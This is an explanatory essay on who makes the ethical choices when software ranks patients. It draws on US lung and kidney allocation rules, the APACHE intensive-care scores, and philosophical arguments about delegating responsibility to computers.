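# Who makes the ethical decisions when software ranks patients: designers, policy committees and reviewing clinicians

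## What a ranking tool settles and what a reviewer can still change

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends options while a person formally makes the decision. In medicine, it may estimate a patient's chance of dying, suggest a treatment, or rank patients for a scarce resource. Transplant services depend on ranking because patients far outnumber donated organs. IBJ's *Thousands of lives depend on a transplant network* put the American waiting list at about 106,000 people, with an average of 22 dying each day while they waited. When an organ becomes available, a computer compares it with the waiting patients and produces a match run, the ranked list of candidates for that organ. The top patient's transplant centre receives an organ offer, which a clinician there accepts or declines. If the clinician declines, the offer moves to the next patient on the list.

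The clinician formally makes the decision, but by the time an organ offer arrives, someone has already decided how much weight to give a patient's risk of dying relative to the years a transplant would add, and whether children or people who live near the donor hospital should get priority. These are value choices, meaning design choices that data alone cannot settle. People disagree about who really makes them and who should answer for them: those who set the tool's aim and weights, those who program it, or the clinicians who review its output.

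### From the aim to the offer

The United States rebuilt its lung ranking a few years ago and documented the work in detail, which makes it a good case to follow. The rules come from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that matches organs with patients under the supervision of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). A nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the network under contract for decades. Two UNOS staff members, Miller and Alcorn, explained the new lung score to the network's Board of Directors in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021) before the Board voted on it.

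The aims come from the law. The federal regulation in eCFR's *Allocation of organs* makes the Board responsible for writing allocation policies. Those policies must rest on sound medical judgment, seek the best use of donated organs, avoid waste and futile transplants, promote patients' access and keep the placing of organs efficient. The regulation also calls for rankings from most to least medically urgent. These aims conflict when the sickest patient is also likely to gain least from the operation, and the regulation has no rule for weighing one aim against another.

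A computer cannot calculate "best use" until someone turns the phrase into a target variable, the quantity that a model predicts. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), an ethnographic study of data science, gives the example of an employer who wants software to find "good" workers. The word has no self-evident meaning, so someone has to define it in terms of something measurable. A badly chosen target can do harm even when the model predicts it accurately. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) recounts an earlier finding that a health-care system's choice to predict patients' healthcare costs led to marked but avoidable racial disparities.

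For lungs, urgency came to mean a patient's expected survival over the next year without a transplant, and benefit came to mean expected survival after a transplant. A score also needs a time horizon, which is how far into the future it counts benefits. The older American score looked one year past the operation. The network's Lung Transplantation Committee extended this to five years, after statisticians advised that five-year predictions were about as reliable as one-year predictions and members of the public complained that one year was too short. The statisticians' advice made the longer horizon feasible, but the Committee still had to judge whether the second to fifth years of life after a transplant should help decide who gets a lung.

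The Committee also chose the weights, the numbers that fix how much each consideration counts. To inform that choice, 196 people compared considerations in pairs in an online exercise, the national transplant registry simulated ten sets of weights in two rounds, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how much a gain on one goal would set back the others. Survival on the waiting list and survival after transplant ended with 25 points each out of 100. The old formula had given waiting-list survival twice the weight of survival after transplant. In the simulations, the equal split produced the best combined survival. Some commenters still objected that forecasts of survival after transplant are less certain and so should count for less. The Committee considered this and kept the equal weights, partly on the ethical ground that the benefit from each organ deserved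 equal weight. Both positions seem reasonable, and it is hard to see what further data would have ended the argument. Darren Stewart, a research scientist who worked on the score, says in UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* that where clinical data cannot show how much efficiency is worth against utility, the answer has to come from "a conversation about what the community values".

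Programmers start work only after all this. Miller and Alcorn expected the IT department to need 9,360 hours to rewrite the waiting list, the score calculators and the match run, and the programmers worked from a specification that already contained the two 25s. Technical staff can still do serious harm, but usually by error and not by taking a moral position. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the modelling behind the lung score wrongly assumed that patients could receive lungs from donors of any blood type, an error that could be recognised without weighing one patient's claim against another's. HRSA's *Policies* lists a change to the blood-type rule for lungs that took effect on 27 September 2023.

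One organisation may employ both the programmers and the people who staff the policy committees. UNOS did so for nearly 40 years. IBJ reports that a White House technology team recommended separating the two, so that the software contractor would no longer also be responsible for matters such as how to weigh the considerations. The government has since begun separating them. A December 2025 table in HRSA's *Modernizing the Nation's Organ Donation, Procurement, and Transplantation System* shows one contractor supporting the Board, UNOS keeping the matching software, another body handling the statistics, and no contractor yet for committee support. UNOS (2026) confirms that it maintains the software and manages the review boards but no longer supports the policy committees. In June 2026 HRSA was still looking for a firm to support them.

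Next, hospital staff enter each patient's test results and diagnoses. This work is mostly clerical, and the network's inspectors compare a sample of the entries with the medical records. But someone could also use false entries to shut a patient out without changing the formula. Federal prosecutors allege that a Houston liver surgeon did this. HHS OIG's *Houston Transplant Doctor Indicted For Making False Statements In Patients' Medical Records* describes a January 2026 indictment over false entries that allegedly made patients ineligible for organs. The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records* reports that the surgeon's lawyer said everything the surgeon did was lawful and in good faith. The case was still before the court in August, according to Click2Houston's *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (2026).

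The computer then adds up the points, and the offer goes out. The value choices lie mainly in the aim, the target variable, the time horizon and the weights, all of which are set before anyone considers a particular patient.

### Two patients and one weight

An invented example shows how much can hang on a weight. Patient A scores 80 for urgency and 40 for expected benefit. Patient B scores 40 for urgency and 70 for benefit. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to urgency, with the rest going to benefit. Then:

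- A's total is 80*w* + 40(1 − *w*), which comes to 40 + 40*w*.
- B's total is 40*w* + 70(1 − *w*), which comes to 70 − 30*w*.

With half the weight on urgency, patient A leads by 60 to 55. With 40% on urgency, patient B leads by 58 to 56. The totals are equal when 70*w* = 30, where *w* is the weight on urgency, so the order changes at about 43%. Only the weight differs between the two rankings, and no measurement of the patients' lungs could show whether it should be above or below 43%.

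The time horizon can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose A is likely to do well for a year after the operation and badly after that, so counting benefit over five years cuts A's benefit score from 40 to 20 and leaves B's at 70. Suppose the weights also change, as the lung committee's did, from two-to-one in favour of urgency to an equal split.

| Urgency to benefit | Benefit counted over | A | B | First |
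|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | one year | 67 | 50 | A |
| 1 to 1 | one year | 60 | 55 | A |
| 2 to 1 | five years | 60 | 50 | A |
| 1 to 1 | five years | 50 | 55 | B |

Either change alone leaves patient A ahead of patient B, but the two together put B first. A committee that voted on the two changes in separate meetings could therefore reverse the order of real patients without ever deciding to do so.

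A reviewer who sees only "A, then B" cannot tell whether A's lead is very large or depends on a weight that some commenters objected to. Showing the totals would help a little, but a reviewer who saw 60 against 55 still would not know that the order reverses at 43%.

People who had worked with the old lung allocation rules for years knew that geography mattered, but not how much. The rules sorted patients into groups, largely by distance from the donor hospital, before comparing how ill they were, so nobody had written down a weight for distance. Researchers fitted a points formula to thousands of past match runs to find the weights that would reproduce them. For adult donors, Miller and Alcorn report, closeness to the donor accounted for 81% of the score and medical priority for 10%. Alcorn told UNOS that many people were shocked.

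### The powers of a reviewer

"Human review" can mean several different powers, and a clinician may have one without the others. Here is how they apply to a surgeon who receives a lung offer in the United States.

- Accept. The centre has an hour to answer an electronic offer with a decline or a "provisional yes", according to OPTN's *Modify Organ Offer Acceptance Limits* (2023). An acceptance carries out the ranking, and adds to it only the judgment that this organ suits this patient.
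- Decline. Federal regulation obliges every allocation policy to preserve this power. Centres also use it in advance: as The Alliance explains, they enter the kinds of donor they would accept for each patient and can alter these criteria at any time. Declines add up, too. *The way forward*, a chapter on the European organ exchange Eurotransplant, points out that unequal outcomes on a waiting list can come from how centres respond to offers and not from the allocation rules.
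- Redirect, which means giving the organ to a different patient from the one the ranking names. The surgeon does not have this power. OPTN's *Allocation out of sequence* states that offers go to potential recipients in order of priority, and not to transplant centres.
- Correct the data. If a test result is out of date, the centre can enter the new one, and the score moves with it.
- Appeal. A centre can ask a review board for an exception when a patient's condition is one that the formula's variables describe badly. A successful request changes that patient's score and leaves the weights alone.
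- Change the rule. Only the Board can do this. Clinicians can sit on its committees or send in comments, as they could on the lung score in August and September 2021, but a new rule comes too late for the patient whose offer prompted the complaint. It can also reach people whom no individual review would. In January 2023 a policy took effect that allowed changes to the waiting times of kidney patients affected by estimates of kidney function that had included race.

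In the case of A and B, where A is ranked first, B's surgeon may think the formula gives urgency too much weight, but has no offer to review. A's surgeon can refuse the lung, but that would be against A's interest, and the lung would go to the next patient in line, who may not be B. Even a surgeon who looks after both patients may not swap them. An exception for B would require some feature of B's illness that the formula misses, and a general objection to the weights doesn't qualify. The surgeon on duty therefore has no remedy when the disagreement is about the value choice itself.

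Some decision-support systems recommend a treatment for a single patient, and the doctor can prescribe something else without affecting other patients' places on a list. How much a reviewer can change depends on the powers that come with the role, which the phrase "a clinician makes the final decision" does not specify.

### Blame, explanation and compensation

Who is responsible if B dies waiting depends on what "responsible" means. Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an outcome, and philosophers usually think it requires some control over what happened and some knowledge of it. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision and answer for it. An institution can assign that duty in advance, whether or not anyone is to blame, so a committee chair may have to defend a weight they voted against. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm.

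The old lung rules show why it helps to keep these apart. Distance dominated the ranking, but apparently nobody had chosen the 81% figure or knew about it, so it is hard to blame anyone in particular. The network could still owe patients an explanation of why a less sick person nearby came first. The difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a part is called the problem of many hands, and it can easily arise when a ranking passes through a regulator, a committee, statisticians, programmers and hospital staff.

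### Sharing out an organ and accepting one

Allocation and acceptance also raise different moral questions. Allocation concerns justice among patients, because a lung given to A is unavailable to B, and the public, which supplies the organs, has a stake in how the rules divide them. Acceptance mostly concerns one patient's interest. A's surgeon considers whether A would do better with this lung today or by waiting for another. The surgeon owes A loyalty, and it would be wrong, or at least very odd, to turn down a good lung because a stranger at another hospital seemed more deserving.

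*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) compares organ allocation with diagnosis. It may be obvious what a program that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays should find, but deciding who should receive a scarce, life-saving organ is an ethical question as well as a medical one. Before anyone can program an answer, people have to agree on values well enough to express them as variables. The United Kingdom did this for livers in 2018, with a national score based on predicted benefit.

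So the same kind of model can be acceptable as advice about one patient but not as a way to rank everyone on the list. A patient might reasonably consent to a surgeon using a model that predicts survival very accurately, but whose workings nobody can explain, as advice on whether to take an offer. Using that model to rank the whole list is harder to defend, because the people it places lower have not consented and are owed a reason. A less accurate model that the network can explain may be the better choice for ranking. A prediction that a patient will drink again or skip medication raises a similar problem. It is useful when discussing that patient's own treatment, but including it in the national formula moves the patient down the list for something that has not happened.

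It also follows that even an excellent reviewer's check at the point of acceptance is a poor check on allocation, because the surgeon is deciding whether to accept an offer, not how patients should be ranked.

### Two simple answers

One view is that the designers decide. Whoever sets the target and the weights has already determined which patient comes first in every pair that will ever appear on the list, and everyone else only administers the result. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation*, a study in human rights law, comes close to this view when it calls the developers "architects" who have to define who is a good candidate for transplant. The term "developers" has to be broad here, since in the lung case the architects were mainly a committee and a board.

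The opposite answer is that the reviewer decides. A ranking is only a proposal, since no organ reaches a patient until a clinician agrees, and the clinician knows things about the patient that the formula leaves out. Professional bodies tend to speak in similar terms. In a position paper for the European Society for Organ Transplantation, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) hold that AI should augment human expertise and not replace it. Their recommendation concerns how to use the tools and does not imply that the reviewer made every choice behind an output. But it is easy to slip into that stronger claim, which suits anyone who would like the responsibility to rest with the clinician.

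The first answer is hard to apply to rules that nobody designed as a whole. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American allocation scores, found that the scores lack explicit goals and clear reasons for their variables. It is hard to credit a designer with an ethical decision when no one can say what the decision was. The second answer treats a veto as if it were a choice between patients. A's surgeon can stop A from getting this lung, but under the American rules no clinician who reviews an offer may choose between A and B.

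## The APACHE score in intensive care and the first arguments about delegation

The claim that the reviewing clinician decides is easier to defend in intensive care than in transplantation. In intensive care, a computer may estimate a patient's risk of dying, but the doctor at the bedside can ignore the estimate. Some of the earliest arguments about handing medical decisions to computers concerned one such tool, APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which measures how ill an intensive care patient is. Thibault (1997), in *Prognosis and Clinical Predictive Models for Critically Ill Patients*, called it the best known of the severity scores.

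### From test results to a risk of death

*APACHE II* (1985) introduced a version of the score that starts with 12 routine measurements, including temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, oxygenation and a rating of consciousness. The further a reading is from normal, the more points the patient gets. Age and serious chronic disease add more points, for a maximum total of 71. Among 5,815 intensive care admissions to 13 hospitals, patients with higher scores were more likely to die in hospital.

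To turn a score into a probability, staff must also name a single main reason for the admission, and the formula applies a coefficient for that diagnosis. Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988), in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*, considered this a weak point. A patient with several failing organs may fit more than one category, and the wrong choice gives the wrong risk. These are also the patients for whom a correct prediction would be most useful.

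*The APACHE III prognostic system* (1991) drew on 17,440 admissions to 40 American hospitals and extended the scale to 299 points. Its equation combines the score with the diagnosis and where the patient was previously treated. Across 78 disease categories, five extra points multiplied the odds of death by between 1.10 and 1.78, depending on the disease. For a patient with a 20% risk of death (odds of 1 to 4), this raises the risk to between about 22% and 31%.

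On the first day, the equation could give 95% of patients an estimate within 3% of the observed death rate. But an estimate can be accurate for a group without helping to identify which patients will die. In Thibault's extreme example, a model that predicts 50 deaths among 100 patients is perfectly accurate if 50 die, even if a doctor who used it to name the 50 got every one wrong. APACHE III was far better than that at distinguishing between patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 90% of the time.

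APACHE involves fewer value choices than the lung score, since nobody had to decide how much one patient's urgency should count against another's benefit. But someone still had to choose which outcome to predict. Models like APACHE almost always predict death in hospital, which Thibault calls the easiest outcome to model. Patients and families also care about how someone will live afterwards, but a patient who goes home severely disabled counts as a survivor like any other.

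### What hospitals did with the score

APACHE II began as a tool for quality assurance, according to Chang and colleagues. A hospital could compare its actual deaths with the number expected for patients that ill, and researchers could check that the groups in a study were equally sick. Thibault found the models extremely useful for comparing units. But when Beck, Taylor and colleagues (1997) applied APACHE II and APACHE III to 1,144 patients in a British unit, more patients died than either version predicted. That could mean that the care was poor or that the formulas fit British patients badly.

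By the 1990s, APACHE Medical Systems was selling the software. A former employee writes in InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?* that the software predicted death, length of stay and the resources a patient would need, and that customers included those who paid for care as well as those who provided it. Insurers could use it to judge whether paying to keep a patient alive was likely to lead to recovery.

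*Data help Miami ICU make hard decisions easier* describes how one customer, Baptist Hospital in Miami, used APACHE III. Doctors there could send patients to critical care on request after certain operations on the arteries of the neck and legs. The software checked whether each patient was receiving any of 33 treatments typical of intensive care and, if not, estimated the chance that the patient would need one. It classed anyone below 10% as low risk. Managers reviewed past cases and moved whole types of patient to a less intensive "step-down" unit, despite some initial resistance from the doctors. The hospital reported saving $824,000 in the first year, and the share of step-down patients who had to return to intensive care fell from 1.03% to 0.52%.

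These are the hospital's own figures, but they suggest that the change did little harm. It also meant that a management policy, instead of a doctor's request, determined where these patients went, without any reviewing doctor having to defer to a computer. The policy used a 10% cutoff, and where to set it depends on how much risk is acceptable on a cheaper ward.

What people feared was that doctors would withdraw treatment because of a score. Some doctors did want scores to inform that decision. At a military hospital in Riyadh, Chang and colleagues wrote a program that turned daily APACHE II scores into predictions that particular patients would die. It worked as follows:

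- The program first raised the score to allow for failing organs. For three or more, it added 8% on the first day of failure.
- If the adjusted score on admission was above 35, it predicted death.
- If the score was between 31 and 35, it waited a day, then predicted death unless the score had dropped by more than 2.5 points.
- On later days, a rise of more than 2.5 points to a level above 27 was enough.

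A newly admitted patient with three failing organs and a score of 33 would get an adjusted score of 35.6, above the threshold of 35, and the program would predict death. With an initial score of 32, the adjusted score would be 34.6, and the program would not predict death that day. The researchers had set the threshold at a level above which no earlier patient had survived. This was partly a value choice, because they accepted that the program would miss many deaths so that it would rarely predict death for someone who might live.

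In the next 210 patients, the program correctly predicted 37 of the 72 deaths and made no false predictions of death. Chang and colleagues put the long-term risk of a false prediction at 1.4%, which matches a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of patients. But a family told that the program predicts death needs to know how often such predictions are wrong. The program had made only 37 of them, and dividing three by 37 gives about 8%.

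A later test's result was close to the higher figure. Arnold, Clyburn and Willis (1992), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, ran the program on the records of 1,155 patients. It correctly predicted about 15% of the 209 deaths, or roughly 31, and made three false predictions, so about one in eleven of its predictions of death was wrong. A change in the unit's antibiotic policy may explain these errors, which would mean that better treatment had made the old thresholds out of date.

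The program did not affect anyone's care in either study. Chang and colleagues kept its predictions out of clinical decisions, and the later test covered patients whose treatment was already over. Williams (1997) reports in *Ethical issues a major focus as Canada hosts intensive and critical care* that Chang told a congress that year the program needed further refinement. Chang also defined futility there as "prolonging the process of dying at great expense". That definition depends partly on a judgment about how much is too much to spend, which a blood test cannot provide.

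Ordinary practice seems to have been far from the feared use. *Hippocrates in the ICU* reports that few clinicians calculated an APACHE score before talking to a family about the end of life. The software did not become popular with hospitals either. California Healthline's *Apache Medical Systems May Sell Off ‘Flagship’ Software* reports that Apache planned to sell most of its products to a larger firm, Cerner, to end its financial troubles.

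### Friedman and Kahn's argument

In *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that computers cannot be responsible for decisions and that designers should not make it look as if they could. With the help of the account in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the argument can be laid out like this:

1. Only something with intentionality can be morally responsible. (Intentionality means having mental states, such as beliefs and aims, that are about something.)
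2. Computers do not have intentionality.
3. So responsibility for what a computer does remains with people.
4. Delegating decisions to a computer, or presenting it as if it were an agent, can hide this.
5. So designers should keep human agency visible.

The second premise relies on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Someone who knows no Chinese could follow a rule book for exchanging Chinese symbols and produce sensible written replies without understanding any of them. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. Other philosophers disagree. Daniel Dennett thought that a sufficiently sophisticated computer could have beliefs about its own beliefs and be a candidate for blame. The dispute makes little difference to APACHE, which is an equation. Even if a hospital used a more sophisticated machine, the people who chose to rely on it would still have to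 answer for that choice.

The fourth premise is that when a computer takes over a task that a person used to be responsible for, people are tempted to think the responsibility has moved to the computer. Friedman and Kahn thought this illusion was strongest when a system was regarded as an established expert in its field, and in closed-loop systems, which act on their own decisions without human oversight. An interface that imitates a person strengthens the illusion. Later research by Friedman and Lynette Millett confirmed that people do attribute responsibility to computers.

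The conclusion also depends on misplaced blame doing harm, which is plausible. If staff blame "the computer" for a death, they have no reason to ask who chose the threshold or entered the data, and the next patient faces the same risk.

Friedman and Kahn recommended open-loop systems, which suggest a course of action that the user may reject. They also wanted users to take part in the design, and interfaces that let people work on files and objects directly, without an apparent go-between. This advice is good but incomplete. An open-loop system makes it easy to identify the doctor who accepts or rejects a prediction, but not the people who chose the target and the weights. Thibault notes that APACHE's developers treated the coefficients of their equation as proprietary, so a doctor could not look them up. Involving doctors in the design would help more with this problem than letting them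 reject the advice.

James Moor had drawn the line in a different place in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He thought that whether a computer should make a given decision was largely an empirical question, to be settled case by case by looking at its competence and the consequences. The exception was decisions about our basic goals and values, which he thought people should keep. So a computer may estimate the risk of death if it does that well, but people should decide what risk makes further treatment pointless. This division is sensible, but the Riyadh program shows how easily a threshold can build a value judgment into a prediction. A doctor who sees only "predicted to die" cannot tell how cautiously the threshold of 35 was chosen.

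### How advice becomes habit

In discussing APACHE, Friedman and Kahn pointed out that an open-loop system can become a closed one without anyone rewriting the software. A hospital adopts the score for consultation, its predictions are mostly right, and staff begin to act on them more or less automatically. A doctor who disagrees then finds it harder to challenge a tool that colleagues treat as an authority. Eventually the prediction determines the treatment, although officially it is still advice.

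Incentives could also encourage doctors to follow the prediction. A doctor who keeps treating a patient despite a very high predicted risk may have to justify the cost to colleagues or an insurer, while a doctor who follows the prediction seldom has to explain anything. Kimberly Cass, who wrote about expert systems in 1996, identified two things that can undermine an expert user's responsibility: a policy that requires the user to follow the advice, and a lack of relevant information about the situation. Habit can have much the same effect as such a policy, but there is no written rule for anyone to object to.

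There is little evidence that this happened with APACHE, and the history suggests otherwise, since most clinicians did not use the score at the bedside. The argument is a prediction about what happens once a tool is trusted and widely used. Experiments have since measured automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's wrong suggestion, in other medical settings. However, *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* discusses cases in which doctors felt that recommendations threatened their freedom and reacted against them, to the point where treatment became less safe.

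The same article argues that giving the doctor the final decision does not by itself protect the doctor's autonomy. It cites an experiment in which most physicians preferred surgery when they read that 90% of patients survived it, but only half did when they read that 10% died. APACHE reports a risk of death, so a designer who displayed the chance of survival instead might change some doctors' decisions without changing the prediction or reducing the doctors' authority to decide.

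If habit is the danger, asking each doctor to be more vigilant is a weak remedy. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguished the ability to override a computer in a particular case from the ability to override it through periodic reviews. A periodic review could compare a year of predictions, treatment decisions and outcomes, and show that doctors had stopped disagreeing with the score. That would come too late for the patients in the sample, so a hospital would also need doctors to be able to override the score in individual cases.

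### Snapper's proposal

Friedman and Kahn wanted to keep responsibility away from the computer, but John Snapper's *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care* (1997) proposed assigning some to it. His model treats the computer as an agent that can have certain duties and be responsible for certain errors. Snapper wanted to spread responsibility in this way so that clinicians would be encouraged to use computers appropriately and society would get more of the benefits. It would also avoid some difficult questions about what caused a harm and which risks anyone could have foreseen.

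A doctor who is blamed both for following a bad prediction and for ignoring a good one may prefer not to look at predictions at all. If the computer is held responsible for some errors, a doctor who uses it competently has less to fear.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Snapper argued in a 1985 paper that computers can make deliberate choices but cannot have the right attitude towards them, such as regret, and so cannot be morally responsible. Snapper's later proposal therefore makes most sense as a way to assign duties, which is closer to accountability than to blame.

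If APACHE had a duty, perhaps it would be to calculate the risk correctly from the data it receives, while the doctor's duty would be to enter the right data and judge whether the prediction suits the patient. An arithmetic error would then be the computer's. But duties matter most when someone fails in them, and APACHE can't explain what happened, apologise and retrain, as a nurse who gives the wrong dose can. Somebody else has to find the fault and fix it.

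The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's later entry of the same title, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), reports the objection that computers cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. It also gives a possible reply from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who compare artificial agents to dogs. We do not hold a dog morally responsible for the damage it does, but we still correct it, and we can likewise modify or delete a program. However, a dog has an owner, and a program also needs someone whose job is to modify it. Deborah Johnson objects that treating the machine as the agent draws attention away from these people.

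In *Responsible computers?*, Stahl defends a weaker idea, "quasi-responsibility", which does not require the computer to be a person or an agent. On this account, responsibility is something people ascribe. That removes the problem of whether computers have minds, but one can still ask what good it does to ascribe responsibility to them.

A computer has no money, so even if it is assigned a duty, compensation has to come from a doctor, a hospital, a manufacturer or an insurer. Pursuit's *Who is at fault when medical software gets it wrong?* reports that under Australian law most of the legal risk falls on the doctor and not on the software developer, because a doctor cannot delegate the duty of care to a computer that only makes recommendations. Snapper's proposal might reduce the doctor's risk, but strict liability would do so more directly. Helen Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s that producers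 of software with a great impact on people should pay for harm from defects whether or not anyone proves them at fault. This would relieve doctors of some of the risk and compensate patients without assigning a duty to the computer.

Snapper's proposal is still useful for sorting errors in advance, so that a doctor knows which ones to look for. It is less useful for value choices. If Baptist Hospital's 10% line was too high, the computer made no mistake in applying it, and questions about the line would be for the people who chose it.

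### The doctor without a score

Doctors' own predictions can also be unreliable, though both sides of this debate can make them sound otherwise. Most intensive care prognoses rest on personal experience and consultation with colleagues, with no formal assessment of risk, according to *Hippocrates in the ICU*. An experienced doctor may make errors that nobody records. Beck and colleagues could show that APACHE underestimated deaths in one unit because every prediction was a number they could check. A doctor's private sense that a patient is "not going to make it" is much harder to check, and if the doctor then withdraws treatment, the patient's death will seem to confirm it.

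This is a good reason to record predictions, but it doesn't show that the computer's are much better than physicians'. Relias Media's *Objectives are unreliable on life support withdrawal* reports that Laurent Glance and colleagues judged APACHE III only slightly better than physicians and called the use of scores in decisions to stop care "extremely controversial". In the study by Arnold and colleagues, consultants had considered the outcome hopeless for 55% of the patients who died, while the program had identified 15%. A fair comparison would also need the number of survivors whose outcome the consultants had considered hopeless.

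Anyone with the records can check how often APACHE is right, but finding out why it gave a particular patient a particular risk is harder when the coefficients are secret. A doctor's judgment may be easier to question, since a family can at least ask the doctor for reasons. Thibault advised treating a prediction like any other diagnostic test, as one piece of information alongside the full clinical picture and the wishes of the patient and family. That seems right, but it does not answer Friedman and Kahn, because as a score becomes more accurate, the case for consulting it grows stronger and doctors will find it harder to disagree with it.

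Severity scores now serve mostly the purposes for which APACHE began. Intensive Care Network lists APACHE IV, from 2006, as the latest version and describes the scores as useful for comparing groups of patients in clinical studies and quality audits. Researchers are studying other tools for the harder decision of whether to continue or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) examined one such system in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*. They note that European units differ significantly in how they make this decision and suggest that the technology may help to standardise it. A common standard could help if the units differ because some doctors misjudge their patients' chances. But if they differ because doctors disagree about when life-sustaining treatment is worthwhile, whoever sets the standard will decide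 that question for everyone.

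## How priorities for kidneys and lungs became formulas in the United States

The United States has set national standards of this kind for kidneys and lungs, and both efforts left a long public record. A computer has ranked kidney patients since 1987, but the present rule dates from 2014 and took about ten years to agree on. David Robinson, who studies software that makes high-stakes public decisions, describes how the rule was developed in *Voices in the Code* (2022). According to Stanford HAI, the book draws on interviews, unpublished archives and the scholarly literature, and Robinson finds much to criticise and admire in the process.

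### Ten years of argument over kidneys

The old kidney rules wasted organs. An elderly patient could receive a young donor's kidney and die while it still worked well, and a young patient could outlive a kidney from an elderly donor and need another. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that UNOS began to rewrite the rules in 2003 and that the early work concentrated on the life-years each transplant would add. These are the difference between how long a patient would probably live with a new kidney and how long on dialysis, the treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys fail. If a 30-year-old could expect 35 years with a transplant and 15 without, and a 65-year-old could expect 12 and 5, the younger patient would gain 20 years and the older one 7. A ranking by life-years would therefore put the younger patient first, however long the older one had waited.

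A 2008 proposal would have favoured younger patients across the board. Doctors wanted it, Robinson told Marketplace's *Who gets a kidney transplant?* (2022), but it would have kept the youngest and healthiest permanently at the front of the line. It would also have disadvantaged many patients of colour, whose health had already suffered from poor social conditions. A patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness that slowly destroys the kidneys, raised perhaps the best objection to favouring the young. Healthy habits had kept this patient's kidneys working longer, so the patient needed a transplant at an older age and would have ranked lower.

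The next plan, called the 20/80 proposal, would have matched the top fifth of kidneys with the fifth of candidates expected to live longest. The other 80% would have gone to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Older patients would have done better than under the 2008 plan, but the government argued that using age so explicitly violated the Age Discrimination Act, which applies to programmes that receive federal money. The network finally adopted a rule that kept the pairing for the top fifth, dropped age-matching and ranked people mainly by waiting time. Statisticians simulated the rule in advance and forecast that the same supply of kidneys would provide about 8,400 extra years of life annually.

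Robinson concludes that public input is "critical but constrained". Patients could influence the debate, but government lawyers ruled out one of the options. The process was also hard to follow, even though everything was published. Even after reading the medical literature, the statutes and the policy documents, Robinson found that a few minutes with an insider could change one's understanding of it. Few of the people arguing about age looked at the boundaries of the local territories within which organs were first distributed, although waiting times could differ twentyfold between territories.

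### How the kidney rule ranks candidates

Federal regulation calls for ranking by medical urgency, but it also makes room for other approaches where technology can keep patients alive, as the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) explains. Dialysis does this for most kidney patients, so the network could rank them mainly by how long they had waited. Leaving aside some smaller adjustments, the rule works like this:

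1. Each year of waiting earns one point. The clock starts on the first day of dialysis, or sooner if the patient is already on the list with kidney function at or below 20, roughly a fifth of normal.
2. Patients who are hard to match get extra points. Some people have antibodies that would attack most donors' kidneys, and OPTN (2024) measures this as the percentage of deceased donors whose kidneys a patient could not safely accept. A patient at 80% gets about 2.5 points, a patient at 99% gets 50, and a patient at 100% gets 202.
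3. The computer grades the donated kidney by how likely it is to fail, using facts about the donor.
4. If the kidney is in the best 20%, candidates in the top 20% for expected survival go ahead of most others. Children, people who once donated an organ themselves and the patients who are hardest to match still come before them. For the remaining kidneys, expected survival hardly matters.

Within each group, patients rank by points. Someone at 80% who has waited two years has about 4.5 points, so they rank ahead of an easily matched patient who has waited four years.

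The measure of expected survival is the Estimated Post Transplant Survival score, or EPTS. A lower score means a longer expected life. For a patient without diabetes, the raw score is the sum of these terms:

- 0.047 for each year of age above 25
- 0.398 for an earlier organ transplant
- 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm
- 0.130 if the patient has not started dialysis

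Diabetes adds 1.262 to the raw score but lowers the other terms by 0.015 for each year of age above 25, 0.237 for an earlier transplant, 0.099 × ln(years on dialysis + 1), and 0.348 if the patient has not started dialysis. A published table then converts the raw score into a percentile.

A 40-year-old who has spent two years on dialysis and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant gets a raw score of 1.05. Age contributes 15 × 0.047, or 0.705, and dialysis contributes 0.315 × ln 3, or 0.346. With diabetes, the same patient would score 1.98, the same as a person of nearly 60 without diabetes who had spent as long on dialysis.

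Age remained in the formula after the legal objection to the 20/80 proposal, but as one input to a forecast, and usually the largest one for patients without diabetes. This is still an improvement on matching by age alone, because a healthy 50-year-old can now outrank a 35-year-old with diabetes. It also affects far fewer organs. The patient with polycystic kidney disease would still lose priority by reaching the list late, but only for the best fifth of kidneys.

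The coefficients came from data on what had happened to earlier patients, but the committee had to choose the 20% line. A survival model cannot determine how many kidneys to give out on the basis of future survival, and one could defend 10% or 30% with much the same arguments. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* argues that the 20% line needs more careful evaluation. The review also objects that the pairing treats length of life as more important than its quality.

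### The race term in a laboratory equation

Waiting time is a count of days, but for a patient who is not yet on dialysis the count starts only when kidney function falls to 20, and laboratories usually estimate kidney function from a blood test. One widely used equation multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. Suppose two patients on the list had the same age, sex and blood results, and the equation without the race term gave 18. If the patient was white, the count would start, but a Black patient would get an estimate of 20.9 and the count would not start until the disease got worse.

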